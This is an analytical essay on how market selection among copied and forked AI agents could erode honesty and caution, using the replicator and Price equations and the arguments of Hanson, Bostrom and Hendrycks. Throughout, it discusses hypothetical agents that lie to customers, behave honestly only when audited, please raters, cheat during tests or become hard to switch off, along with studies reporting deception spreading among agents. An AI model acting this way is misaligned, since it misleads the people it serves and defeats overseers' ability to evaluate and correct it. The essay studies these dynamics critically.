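# Market selection among copyable AI agents and the erosion of costly values

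## Costly values, copying and selection

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as selling a product or repairing a program. Firms can copy agents exactly and alter them cheaply, and they have reason to run more of the ones that earn more. Suppose a retailer sells water filters through two AI agents. They use the same model, tools and written instructions, except that one agent has an extra line forbidding it to tell customers anything false. Customers often ask whether the filter removes lead, which it does not. The honest agent admits this and loses some sales that the other closes, so it makes 20 sales per 100 conversations while the other makes 22.

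Each month the owner reallocates running copies in proportion to the revenue each agent brought in. The ratio of dishonest to honest copies then grows by a tenth every month, and after two years the honest agent, which began with half the conversations, handles about one in eleven. This happens even though nobody ordered the agents to lie, neither agent changed, and the owner may never have wanted a dishonest sales force.

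### The terms

An *agent* here means a particular combination of model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), instructions and tools. A *copy* is another running instance of the same combination. A *fork* is a separately run version made by rewriting the instructions or training the model further. The retailer's honest agent is a fork of the other, made by adding a line to its instructions. An agent and all the copies and forks that descend from it form a *lineage*.

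Researchers often use "lineage" more narrowly. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), an evolutionary model of how agents weigh a task against rules of conduct, applies the word to a population of copies that follow one policy. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a family tree in which a pretrained model is the root, every other model has exactly one parent, and each link is a round of further training. That tree cannot include a fork that differs only in its instructions, like the one in the filter shop.

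A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as telling the truth even when lying would be advantageous. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* runs the agent and takes its earnings.

*Fitness* is the rate at which an agent gains running copies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the word in much the same way, for the degree to which an AI system propagates. Fitness differs from profit, since a very profitable trading agent may run as a single copy, while a free assistant that loses money on every conversation may run as millions. Fitness is defined as a rate because counting each individual's offspring can mislead. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two types of organism that always split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, but the fast type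 grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slow one by about 1.41, so the fast type takes over.

### Three conditions for natural selection

That example comes from a paper on how to state Darwin's theory in general terms. The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduces the theory to three principles: individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) corrects the third principle by requiring offspring to inherit the trait rather than fitness. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height gives that generation no advantage.

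Variation among software agents comes from forks. Developers and deployers make most forks on purpose, but these still count as variation because Godfrey-Smith does not require it to be random. He grants that selection may explain less when the variation already has a direction. For example, if every deployer deletes the honesty line in the same week, selection explains little of the change.

Software differs from animals most in how it inherits traits. An exact copy of an agent inherits everything, and a fork inherits less but still a good deal. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of some two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that models of the same family resemble each other significantly. But for selection to spread a trait, the parents with many offspring also have to be the ones whose offspring resemble them, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia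 of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry takes from the philosopher Samir Okasha. For example, an honest agent could be the most forked on the market and still leave no honest descendants if everyone who forks it removes the honesty.

Differential reproduction means that some agents gain copies faster than others, as in the filter shop. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel points to the gap on Hugging Face between models with millions of downloads and models with none. This gap suggests differential reproduction, although a download is not yet a running copy. Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin observes that it occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in excess broth if they divide at different speeds. Abundant computing power would therefore not protect the honest agent's share of the population, even if its number of copies kept rising.

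An owner who picks agents is arguably breeding them, which would make the selection artificial rather than natural. Godfrey-Smith thinks this distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Hendrycks agrees and adds that people under competitive pressure mostly pick whatever keeps them competitive. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, does separate "breeder" settings, in which humans set the criterion and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises from an open environment. The distinction doesn't affect whether the agents' shares shift, but it greatly affects whether anyone can change the selection criterion.

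As the Stanford entry notes, a population can meet the three conditions without changing if selection holds several variants in balance. The conditions also do not determine the direction or speed of any change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore call for measurable thresholds at which an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

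### What makes a value costly

A *costly value* is a disposition that makes an agent spread more slowly, in a given environment, than an otherwise identical agent without it. If r stands for fitness, the cost of a value v in an environment E is

cost(v, E) = r(without v, E) − r(with v, E),

and the value is costly there when the difference is positive. The comparison is between twins and the unit is copies. Admirable values can have a cost of zero or less.

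A costly value can disadvantage an agent in three ways. Honesty mostly does so through *forgone gains*, such as a sale that a lie would have closed. Hendrycks argues that an agent under the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one under the rule "don't get caught", and falls behind when an undetected breach would help. The loss depends on how often such occasions arise, so an agent that never lies forgoes nothing in a market where lying would never be profitable.

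Caution takes time and effort. A careful sales agent checks the specification sheet, asks a human about unclear cases and declines some jobs. Caution should take less of both as checking gets easier. A model can easily leave out this time and effort. Brennan and colleagues, for example, let their agents choose only between doing the task and observing the rule, and acknowledge that this excludes asking for clarification or deferring to a human.

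Helping others uses resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an "aligned" instance that gives up some of its resources to provide a service to people, and a "self-directed" one that puts everything into its own replication. Greater skill does not remove the aligned instance's disadvantage, because giving up resources is how it helps. If the people who benefit then support all AI lineages alike, the lineages that gave nothing share the return.

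### Selection, adaptation and incentives

*Selection* is change in a population that occurs because some agents gain copies faster than others, while each agent stays the same. *Adaptation* is change in an agent's own behaviour, through training, revised instructions or imitation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper that compares how fast populations of agents adjust to a new environment, treats these as two ways the same average can change. Suppose half of all agents lie in 10 percent of sales conversations and the other half lie in 50 percent, for an average of 30 percent. The average rises to 40 percent if the less honest agents grow to three quarters of the population. It also rises to 40 percent if the shares stay the same and the more honest agents learn to lie in 30 percent of conversations, so the average alone is not enough to tell selection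 from adaptation.

Behaviour can shift in a third way, when incentives change but the agent's values do not. Imagine an agent instructed to maximise sales net of refunds. It tells the truth in a country where refunds are easy to get and lies in a country where they are not. Its weights, its instructions and the value it acts on are the same in both places. Brennan and colleagues make this distinction within economics. Theories of incentives generally take an agent's preferences as given, while evolutionary theories of preferences try to explain how the agent came to have them.

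This difference determines what a remedy can achieve. If a new law makes refunds easy everywhere, the refund-counting agent becomes truthful as soon as it learns of the law. Agents that learned to lie in training need new training or new instructions. Where selection did the damage, the law changes which agents gain copies from then on, but the honest agents still have to multiply again, which takes longer the rarer they have become. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection alone can never restore the better behaviour if no agent still has it. Learning can, because it does not require an agent that already behaves that way. Software has one advantage over wildlife here, because a deployer who archived the honest agent can restart it, provided they want it back.

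The distinction between selection and adaptation is slightly less clear in training. Brennan and colleagues describe a training loop that runs many instances of one model, carries forward those whose actions earned a reward and drops the rest. They call this selection, but if the loop then updates the model's weights, the result is a changed agent, which is adaptation under the definitions above.

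### Hard cases

Some buyers prefer a seller that admits a product's faults. Where enough of them can recognise such a seller, through reputation or otherwise, the honest agent gains copies faster than its twin, so its honesty is not a costly value. This follows from defining cost relative to an environment, and biology has similar examples. Lewontin reports an experiment on self-copying RNA in which a mutant resistant to a chemical inhibitor copied faster than the ordinary strain only when the inhibitor was present. Both strains doubled every 1.0 minutes without the inhibitor, which slowed the ordinary strain to one doubling every 4.1 minutes and the mutant to one every 2.0.

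In Brennan and colleagues' model, always pursuing the task is the fastest-growing policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task. Any copies that stop to observe a rule slow the lineage's growth. But the policy of always pursuing the task dies out in an environment that sometimes rewards conduct. Whether honesty is a disadvantage therefore depends on the market.

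Honesty that depends on being observed is harder to classify. Suppose an agent tells the truth whenever an auditor might read the conversation and lies otherwise. This disposition differs from honesty and is less costly, because the agent gets the same credit as an honest one when watched and makes extra sales when not. Selection acts only on what agents do, and an owner who sees only the audited conversations will rate the two as equally honest and the second as the better seller. The definition is ambiguous here, because "an otherwise identical agent without it" can mean several rivals. Honesty may cost nothing compared with an agent that lies at every chance and gets caught, but still cost something compared with one that lies only in private. Harsher penalties do not necessarily remove the private liar's advantage. In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao show that with imperfect evaluation,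 genuine compliance wins only in a middle range of penalties. Self-directed behaviour does better when penalties are weak, and very strong penalties can make evasion or the appearance of compliance more advantageous.

Caution can also protect a lineage from a rare, ruinous loss. Brennan and colleagues work through a case in which the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and observing the rule in the other 20 percent. All copies face the same outcome at once, and those that took the unrewarded action leave no successors. A lineage that always goes for the task does best until the first generation that rewards the rule, which arrives after five generations on average and wipes it out. Caution is therefore a costly value over three good generations, but it keeps the lineage alive over thirty. Fitness has to be measured as the growth rate over a period long enough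 to include the disaster. The result depends heavily on the disaster being shared. If each copy ran its own separate risk, always taking the task would be the fastest-growing policy.

An owner who reviews an agent's earnings every month will usually see only good months. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that human breeders must judge complex systems by their visible behaviour, and so have limited means of testing for rare catastrophic failures. Caution looks wasteful to a breeder in this position. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say that the conditions under which selection favours cautious agents over overconfident ones still need to be studied.

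### The levels at which selection acts

Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which passes on its structure when it is copied, from the interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* entry describes the interactor as the thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to be copied more than others. In the filter shop, the replicator is a file of weights and a page of instructions, but several things could count as the interactor.

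Selection may act on a single *running instance*. Brennan and colleagues mention customers who rehire whichever instance finished their previous job, and platforms that shut out an instance for breaking a rule. It may act on the *agent*, when an owner compares how much money two sets of instructions bring in. Deployers who abandon one developer's model for another's are selecting among *model lines*, meaning a model with its successors and every agent built on them. When a *firm* fails, all its agents stop with it, good and bad. How selection affects a value depends partly on where the value is stored. A deployer can delete an honesty rule from the instructions in a minute, whereas honesty trained into the weights reaches every deployer of that model and becomes more or less common largely as the model line does.

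A behavior that succeeds at one level can fail at another. In the 80-to-20 case, a copy that always takes the task succeeds in 80 percent of generations. A copy in a lineage that divides its members 80 to 20 between task and rule succeeds in only 68 percent, but this is the lineage that lasts. Lewontin describes a sharper conflict in the mould *Aspergillus*, where an abnormal particle multiplies faster inside the cell than the normal one, but an organism left with only the abnormal kind dies, and the two pressures balance. A retailer could face a similar conflict if the lying agent became more common inside the firm every month while courts and regulators closed firms whose agents all lie. Which pressure prevails would depend partly on timing, and an owner can reallocate copies far more often than a court can close a company.

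## The argument that competition removes costly values

In the filter shop example, the honest agent lost most of its share because we assumed all the conditions needed for that to happen. Several writers have argued that real competition would create similar conditions, either among copied human minds or among AI agents. For honesty and caution, the argument is as follows.

1. Deployed agents differ in how honest and how cautious they are.
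2. Copies and forks inherit these traits.
3. Agents with these traits gain copies more slowly than otherwise identical agents without them.
4. Nothing offsets the disadvantage.
5. So the share of honest and cautious agents falls towards zero.

Premise 3 is about month-to-month growth in today's markets. Premise 4 excludes anything that might make up for the slower growth, whether it comes later or from outside, such as a reputation that takes years to build.

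The conclusion does follow, provided the disadvantage stays above some fixed minimum. Let p be the honest share, and suppose dishonest agents multiply faster by a factor of 1 + s each month. After t months,

p_t / (1 − p_t) = p_0 / (1 − p_0) × (1 + s)^(−t).

If s is 0.1, as in the filter shop example, honest agents fall from half the population to about 1 percent in four years. If s is 0.01, the same decline takes about 38 years. The main disagreement is over the argument's premises.

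### What the premises require

One dishonest agent is enough to satisfy premise 1, because selection can multiply it. The premise fails only if every agent in use is equally honest, for instance if one developer supplies them all and nobody can alter them. Hendrycks describes such a case, in which a trustworthy laboratory develops human-level AI first and dominates the market, but he calls it highly improbable.

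Inheritance need not be perfect, but the imperfections matter. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that amounts to

change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring,

where z is the trait, f is fitness, f̄ is average fitness, and parents with more offspring count for more in the last term. In the filter shop, let z be 1 for an honest agent and 0 for a dishonest one. The covariance in the first month is −0.024, so the honest share drops by 2.4 percentage points. Now suppose the owner's staff put the honesty line back into 5 percent of the dishonest copies every month. This adds 0.026, and the honest share rises slightly instead. It eventually settles at 55 percent. If the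 staff restore only 1 percent of copies a month, it settles at 11 percent, which is low but well above zero. Forks that delete the line push the other way.

Premise 3 has to hold, and keep holding, in the markets where the agents work. An agent may be too clumsy to lie profitably, or the disadvantage of honesty may shrink over time. If the filter shop's 10 percent gap halved every six months, perhaps because customers found it easier to check claims, the honest share would level off at about 29 percent.

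Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it covers so much. Buyers who learn to recognise honest sellers could provide an offset, as could courts, insurers, or an owner who keeps an honest agent on principle. But a small offset only slows the decline. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the people who choose which agents to run. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is.

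### Hanson on copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), applying it to people rather than designed agents. He supposes that engineers learn to model a particular person's brain in a computer before anyone can design human-level AI. The resulting model, called an *upload*, behaves as the original person would, and anyone with the hardware can copy it along with its skills and memories.

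Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself around. She agrees to a new copy whenever it could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it starts out owing the price of its own hardware. She therefore keeps copying until the wage for contract law falls to her minimum. If lawyers earn 100 and most would stop copying at 60, one who accepts 30 will continue until the wage is near 30. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of her make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Hanson assumes only a few people with this attitude, but enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high.

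People differ in the wages they will accept, so falling wages also change which values are common. Hanson expects that the values of the few original uploads willing to work for the least will soon dominate. Copying passes on values far more reliably than upbringing does. Lenders speed this up by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, selection favours whatever brings a lineage the greatest long-term financial return. Uploads who are shy of copying lose out, and so do those who copy wildly for the pleasure of having copies, although they become numerous for a while. Lineages also give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't raise productivity enough to cover its cost.

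In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out the scenario in detail. He estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs as "ems" (brain emulations), and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. Hanson told MIT IDE, a digital-economy programme at MIT, in an interview that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

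Hanson expects these winners to be fairly honest. He thinks ems will be conscientious and agreeable, because such people are more productive, and will lie less than people do now, because most ems are old in subjective years. Clans also have reputations, which help firms trust them. But ems are less candid with their bosses, flattering them more and criticising them less. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objects that such narrow selection should produce much stranger workers than Hanson describes: "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. Such workers would lose more of ordinary human life, but Caplan does not predict that they would be dishonest.

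Only part of this applies to AI agents. A deployer pays for an agent's hardware and keeps its earnings, so the agent has no minimum wage to bargain with. The lenders' role still applies, because someone with money looks for the candidate whose values they expect to bring the best return and pays for more copies of it.

### Bostrom on activities valued for their own sake

Hanson argued in 1994 that almost everyone could gain from uploading, because total wealth would rise. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how a richer world could still be a disaster. He calls agents *eudaemonic* if they stay conscious and keep interests they pursue for their own sake, such as art, games, love and friendship.

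In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over more of their thinking to specialised modules, because buying arithmetic or language skills is cheaper than maintaining their own. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient rivals outcompete them. The result may be great wealth with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but the fittest are those who do only repetitive work.

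Bostrom wants to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, but he doesn't claim that either outcome will happen. He supposes premise 3 when he writes that if some agents choose a eudaemonic life while others maximise fitness, then "by assumption" the fitness-maximisers prevail.

Bostrom does argue for premise 4. He is sceptical that art and play would survive as signals of qualities that are hard to observe, which is how people and peacocks use extravagant displays. This is partly because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would certify the same qualities with fewer resources. The same auditor would help honest sellers, who often lose sales because buyers cannot see that they are honest.

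Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of population and wealth keeps shrinking. He regards even the shrinking share as a disaster, because their rivals use up resources that could have served better ends. Some eudaemonic agents might survive even an open war for resources by joining the winning alliance on terms that protect them permanently. But the damage could begin before any selection takes place, if states that expect to lose abandon their eudaemonic policies. His remedy is a single world-level authority that can change which traits are fit.

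*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala 2012) compares Bostrom's worry to a 1967 experiment. Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in a dish with all the raw materials it needed, and repeatedly moved some of the strands to a new dish. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied faster. The comparison also shows how much the argument depends on premise 4. The RNA could lose the instructions for a protein coat because it didn't need a coat in the dish, but outside the dish a virus without those instructions would have had trouble infecting anything.

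### Hendrycks on AI agents

Hendrycks applies the argument directly to AI, and with more confidence. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He expects variation because firms, armies and individuals want different things from their agents, and because a varied group makes better decisions and is less likely to be disabled by a single fault. Inheritance, which he calls retention, is easy for software because developers adapt earlier versions and reuse their training data, and agents can imitate other agents. Rapid progress doesn't prevent it, since each version need only resemble the one before it. As for fitness, accurate and cheap agents will spread, but so will agents that merely appear useful or are hard to switch off. A company is more likely to switch off an agent that is simple to deactivate than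 one that its daily operations depend on.

He also thinks that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Programmers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, but the later program AlphaZero taught itself to play, and large language models have acquired abilities that their developers did not anticipate. This history gives premise 3 only loose support, because the developers gave up transparency for much greater capability, whereas the premise is about agents that differ only in their honesty or caution.

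Hendrycks's definition of selfishness causes a further difficulty. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey he wrote with colleagues, draws on his argument in a section on evolutionary pressures and gives the example of an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless. By this definition, an honest and careful bookkeeping agent becomes selfish when it replaces a human bookkeeper. Selection could favour agents that are selfish in this sense without making agents less honest, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument about deception.

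The argument begins with training. Human raters reward answers they believe to be true, so an agent that knows more than its raters can score higher by telling them what they expect to hear. Agents can also learn to behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Punishment may not remove the tendency to cheat. Human societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations, but people who cheat only when they expect to get away with it have survived.

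Hendrycks then considers whether the forces that make animals and people cooperate would protect humans, and argues that they mostly would not. Reciprocity makes sense for an AI only as long as people have something to offer. Kinship would lead AIs to favour each other. When groups compete, those that include humans lose if the humans contribute nothing. Moral reasoning would help only if it leads to truths that are good for humans and the AIs act on them. These objections are strongest for AIs far more capable than people. A filter-selling agent still depends on its customers and its owner, so by Hendrycks's own account reciprocity can work in that case.

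Hendrycks argues that even if developers could read an agent's beliefs and ensure that it only asserted what it believed, evolution would favour self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people hide the truth from themselves so that they can hide it from others, and Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An agent that sincerely believes a dangerous plan is safe will report that it is safe. In the filter shop, an agent that truly believed the filter removes lead would pass the honesty check and make the sale.

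This is a good objection to relying on honesty checks alone. It doesn't quite show that honesty disappears, because the self-deceived agent still says what it believes, though its beliefs are less accurate. An agent that is wrong about its product will also misjudge returns and legal risk, and Hendrycks doesn't weigh the resulting losses against the extra sales.

His most sweeping claim, *fitness convergence*, is that if agents can edit their own values, those that come to value fitness directly will outcompete those that value anything else, until no other value remains. He concludes that the basic conditions guarantee natural selection and leave open only how intense it will be, which depends on how fast agents adapt, how much they vary and how hard they compete. But the conditions also leave open the direction of selection, which is the main question for honesty.

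### How the versions compare

| | Hanson | Bostrom | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplies | Emulations of particular people | Uploads and modules taken from them | AI agents and their designs |
| Who profits | Lenders, other owners of capital, the top clans | The most efficient agents, possibly with nobody conscious among them | Firms and states at first, then the AIs |
| What is lost | Leisure, "frills", reluctance to copy | Play, love and art, perhaps consciousness | Honesty, respect for law, eventually every value except fitness |
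| 1. Agents differ | Argued: people accept different wages | Assumed, as plainly true of people | Argued |
| 2. Copies inherit | Argued: copying is exact | Argued, with doubts about later drift | Argued |
| 3. Slower growth | Argued for leisure, from wages and lending | Assumed | Argued for honesty, mostly by example |
| 4. No offset | Mostly assumed | Argued in part | Argued at length |

Hanson makes the strongest argument for premise 3, but it concerns leisure, which reduces output almost by definition. Honesty has no such fixed link to lost income. Hendrycks relies on cases in which deception worked, including Volkswagen's, which worked only until investigators exposed it. Hanson is weaker on premise 4. In a passage that Econlib quotes from his book, he assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

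Harris's mathematical model shows how much the conclusion depends on such assumptions. In it, AIs design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Average fitness need not rise and can fall to zero, but it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Under those conditions, if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. The model assumes that deception adds to fitness, so it shows what follows from premise 3 but does not support the premise.

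Direct tests of the argument are recent. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) calls the earlier arguments largely abstract and sets out to test them. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents competing for bids gradually became more deceptive, even where honest strategies remained viable.

### Rare is not extinct

Even if selection favours dishonest agents, some honest ones may remain, partly because new ones keep appearing, as when the filter shop's staff restored the honesty line. In the model in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 users tend to imitate those whose AI assistants perform better. Random changes keep introducing new variants, so no single type takes over completely, and the population fluctuates around an equilibrium. Some types might still be very rare.

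Honest agents may also survive in a niche where lying brings little gain. For example, an agent that reconciles accounts with bank records gains little from reporting a false total, because the error is soon discovered. But honesty has no advantage in a niche where lying is merely unhelpful. A deployer might bring in the agent that won the filter market, since its willingness to lie is no disadvantage in bookkeeping as long as it doesn't lie there. Honest agents are secure in the niche only if honesty is an advantage there or deployers choose their bookkeeping agents separately.

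The advantage of lying may also reverse as lying becomes common. Hendrycks himself notes that stable outcomes in evolution often include a mixture of deceivers and others. Suppose the honest filter agent always makes 20 sales per 100 conversations. The dishonest one makes 26 when almost every seller is honest and customers are trusting, 22 when half the sellers lie, and 18 when all of them lie, because most customers then check its claims. The honest share settles at a quarter, where the two agents sell equally well.

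An honest agent's advantage over a dishonest one depends on customers being able to tell them apart. Customers' checks hurt the dishonest agent because its claims fail them. If customers cannot check and become suspicious of every seller, both agents lose sales, and the honest one may gain no advantage.

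## How exact copying changes the speed and direction of selection

### The replicator equation

An owner can copy a software agent in minutes, whereas training a person to do the same job takes months or years. How much this speeds up selection depends on what happens in each *copying cycle*, a round in which owners review results and adjust how many copies of each agent they run.

Suppose there are N_H honest and N_D dishonest copies. Over one cycle, each honest copy becomes w_H copies on average, and each dishonest copy becomes w_D. The new numbers are w_H N_H and w_D N_D, so

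new odds = (w_H / w_D) × old odds,

where the odds are the ratio of honest to dishonest copies. If the two growth factors stay fixed, the odds shrink by the same factor in every cycle. The honest share p changes by

Δp = p(w_H − w̄) / w̄ = p(1 − p)(w_H − w_D) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average growth factor, p w_H + (1 − p) w_D. This is the *replicator equation* for two types. A type gains share when it grows faster than the average, and loses share when it grows more slowly.

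Suppose honest agents start at 90 percent of the population and dishonest agents multiply by a factor 5 percent larger each cycle. The ratio of honest to dishonest agents starts at 9 to 1 and is divided by 1.05 each cycle. Honest agents are down to 10 percent when the ratio reaches 1 to 9, an 81-fold fall that takes ln 81 / ln 1.05, or about 90 cycles. At one cycle a year, the decline takes about 90 years, and at one a week, it takes less than two. The honest share falls by only 0.45 percentage points in the first cycle, by about 1.2 points per cycle near the halfway mark, and by less than 0.05 points per cycle when it reaches 1 percent.

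When agents deal with each other, their growth factors can change as the population mix changes. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the replicator equation to language-model agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. An agent's fitness is its average payoff against the current mix of opponents. When the agents could not communicate, the neutral type was a stable end point in 86 percent of the study's random draws and the deceptive type in 26 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because a game can have several stable end points, in which case the starting mix determines which one the population reaches. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a population split equally among cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximising agents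 moved mostly towards the plain payoff-maximisers in one game. A steady 5 percent advantage for dishonesty is therefore an assumption about a particular market and may not hold in others.

### What a faster cycle changes

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not absolute time, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. In slides for an AI safety course, he expects new versions to appear second by second.

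The drop from 90 years to 90 weeks depends on the unstated assumption that dishonest agents gain 5 percent every cycle, however short the cycle is. If they gain 5 percent a year instead, they gain only about 0.1 percent per weekly cycle. The honest share then takes 88 years to fall to 10 percent, two years less than with yearly copying, because the gains compound more often.

Which assumption is right depends on how owners decide what to copy. In the filter shop, the owner reallocates copies in proportion to revenue. The dishonest agent brings in 10 percent more than the honest one in any week or month, so if the owner switches to weekly reallocation, the ratio of dishonest to honest copies grows by 10 percent a week. Faster copying therefore speeds up selection. But if each agent's earnings have to pay for its new copies, faster copying hardly speeds up selection, because a week's earnings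 pay for few copies and reviewing the accounts more often brings in hardly any extra money.

Frequent reviews also make each result depend more on luck. If each agent has 100 conversations a week, the honest one will outsell the dishonest one in about a third of weeks. The shares would fluctuate weekly, although the long-run trend would be the same.

Even "5 percent faster" is ambiguous. It could mean that honest agents grow by 10 percent a year and dishonest ones by 10.5 percent, in which case the honest share would take nearly a thousand years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises biologists for comparing strains by the ratio of their growth rates, because the speed of selection depends on the difference between the rates. Measuring selection per generation causes similar confusion. *Incorporating genetic selection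 into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends stating the strength of selection per year, since one research group assumed two malaria generations a year and another assumed six. Calendar time is also the safer unit for AI agents, whose copying cycle might last an hour or a year. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation of evolvable AI but accept that any estimate of the timescale deserves only limited confidence.

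### Limited demand

Customer demand also limits the number of copies. Suppose customers want 10,000 agents, and the market starts with 900 honest copies and 100 dishonest ones. If honest copies increase by 5 percent per cycle and dishonest ones by 10.25 percent, the ratio of honest to dishonest copies still falls by a factor of 1.05 each cycle. The market fills after about 38 cycles, when 58 percent of agents are still honest, and that share stays the same if nobody replaces a running copy.

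Chevin models a similar case with two strains that have the same maximum population. Selection between them falls to zero as the population nears that limit, but it stays at full strength if the faster-growing strain also has a suitably higher limit.

A full market therefore protects honest agents only while owners leave running copies in place. The filter shop may have the same number of conversations every month, but its owner keeps moving them from the honest agent to the dishonest one.

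### The Price equation

The replicator equation, as used so far, assumes that copies never differ from their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, drops that assumption. Harris uses it in his model of self-designing AIs. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives it in a few lines.

Give each type of agent i a number z_i, such as the proportion of conversations in which it lies. Let q_i be the type's share of the current population, and q_i′ the share of the next population that descends from it. Let z_i′ be the average lying rate among those descendants, whatever they have become. The population average then changes by

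Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i.

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′ z_i gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i).

Since fitness w_i determines how many descendants each type has, q_i′ equals q_i w_i / w̄. Substituting this in gives the usual form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄,

where Cov is the covariance across the population, E is the average and Δz is the difference between descendants and parent.

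The covariance term is the change due to selection. It is positive when agents that lie more also leave more copies. The other term is the change in transmission, or how far descendants differ from their parents. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier article in Frank's series, points out that a parent with few descendants contributes little to this second term. A flaw that appears when a developer retrains the most widely copied agent therefore affects the term far more than the same flaw in an agent that hardly anyone runs.

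The equation separates selection from adaptation, which the average alone does not distinguish. Suppose again that the average lying rate rises from 30 to 40 percent. All ten points belong to the selection term if the rise came from less honest agents multiplying, and to the transmission term if it came from more honest agents learning to lie more. The replicator equation is the special case in which z is 1 for honest agents and 0 for dishonest ones, and z does not change in transmission.

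The division also depends on what i stands for. If it stands for agents, the decline of honesty in the filter shop is selection. If it stands for firms, the retailer is a single unit that has become less honest, and the same decline counts as transmission. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats finished models and their lineages as the units of selection. Weight updates during a training run then count as development, like an organism's growth. On this view, if a training run makes a new model less honest than its predecessor, that change belongs in the transmission term.

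The Price equation cannot forecast by itself, because someone has to supply the fitnesses and the changes in transmission for every future cycle. Nowak and Highfield complain that people who use it can wrongly believe they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, because it rewrites the total change in another form, but he thinks the new form makes selection easier to understand. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes that economists have used it to study firms.

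### Exact copies and altered ones

An exact copy lies as often as its parent did, so the transmission term is zero and selection alone determines the direction of change. When people pass on a way of working, by contrast, it changes a little each time, so an honest team can become less honest even if nobody profits from the change.

Even when copying is exact, luck still affects which agents get copied. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows how much luck can matter. Each run started with 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. In a neutral condition, the experimenters removed two agents at random every round and replaced them with altered versions of other randomly chosen agents. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived, although no agent had any advantage.

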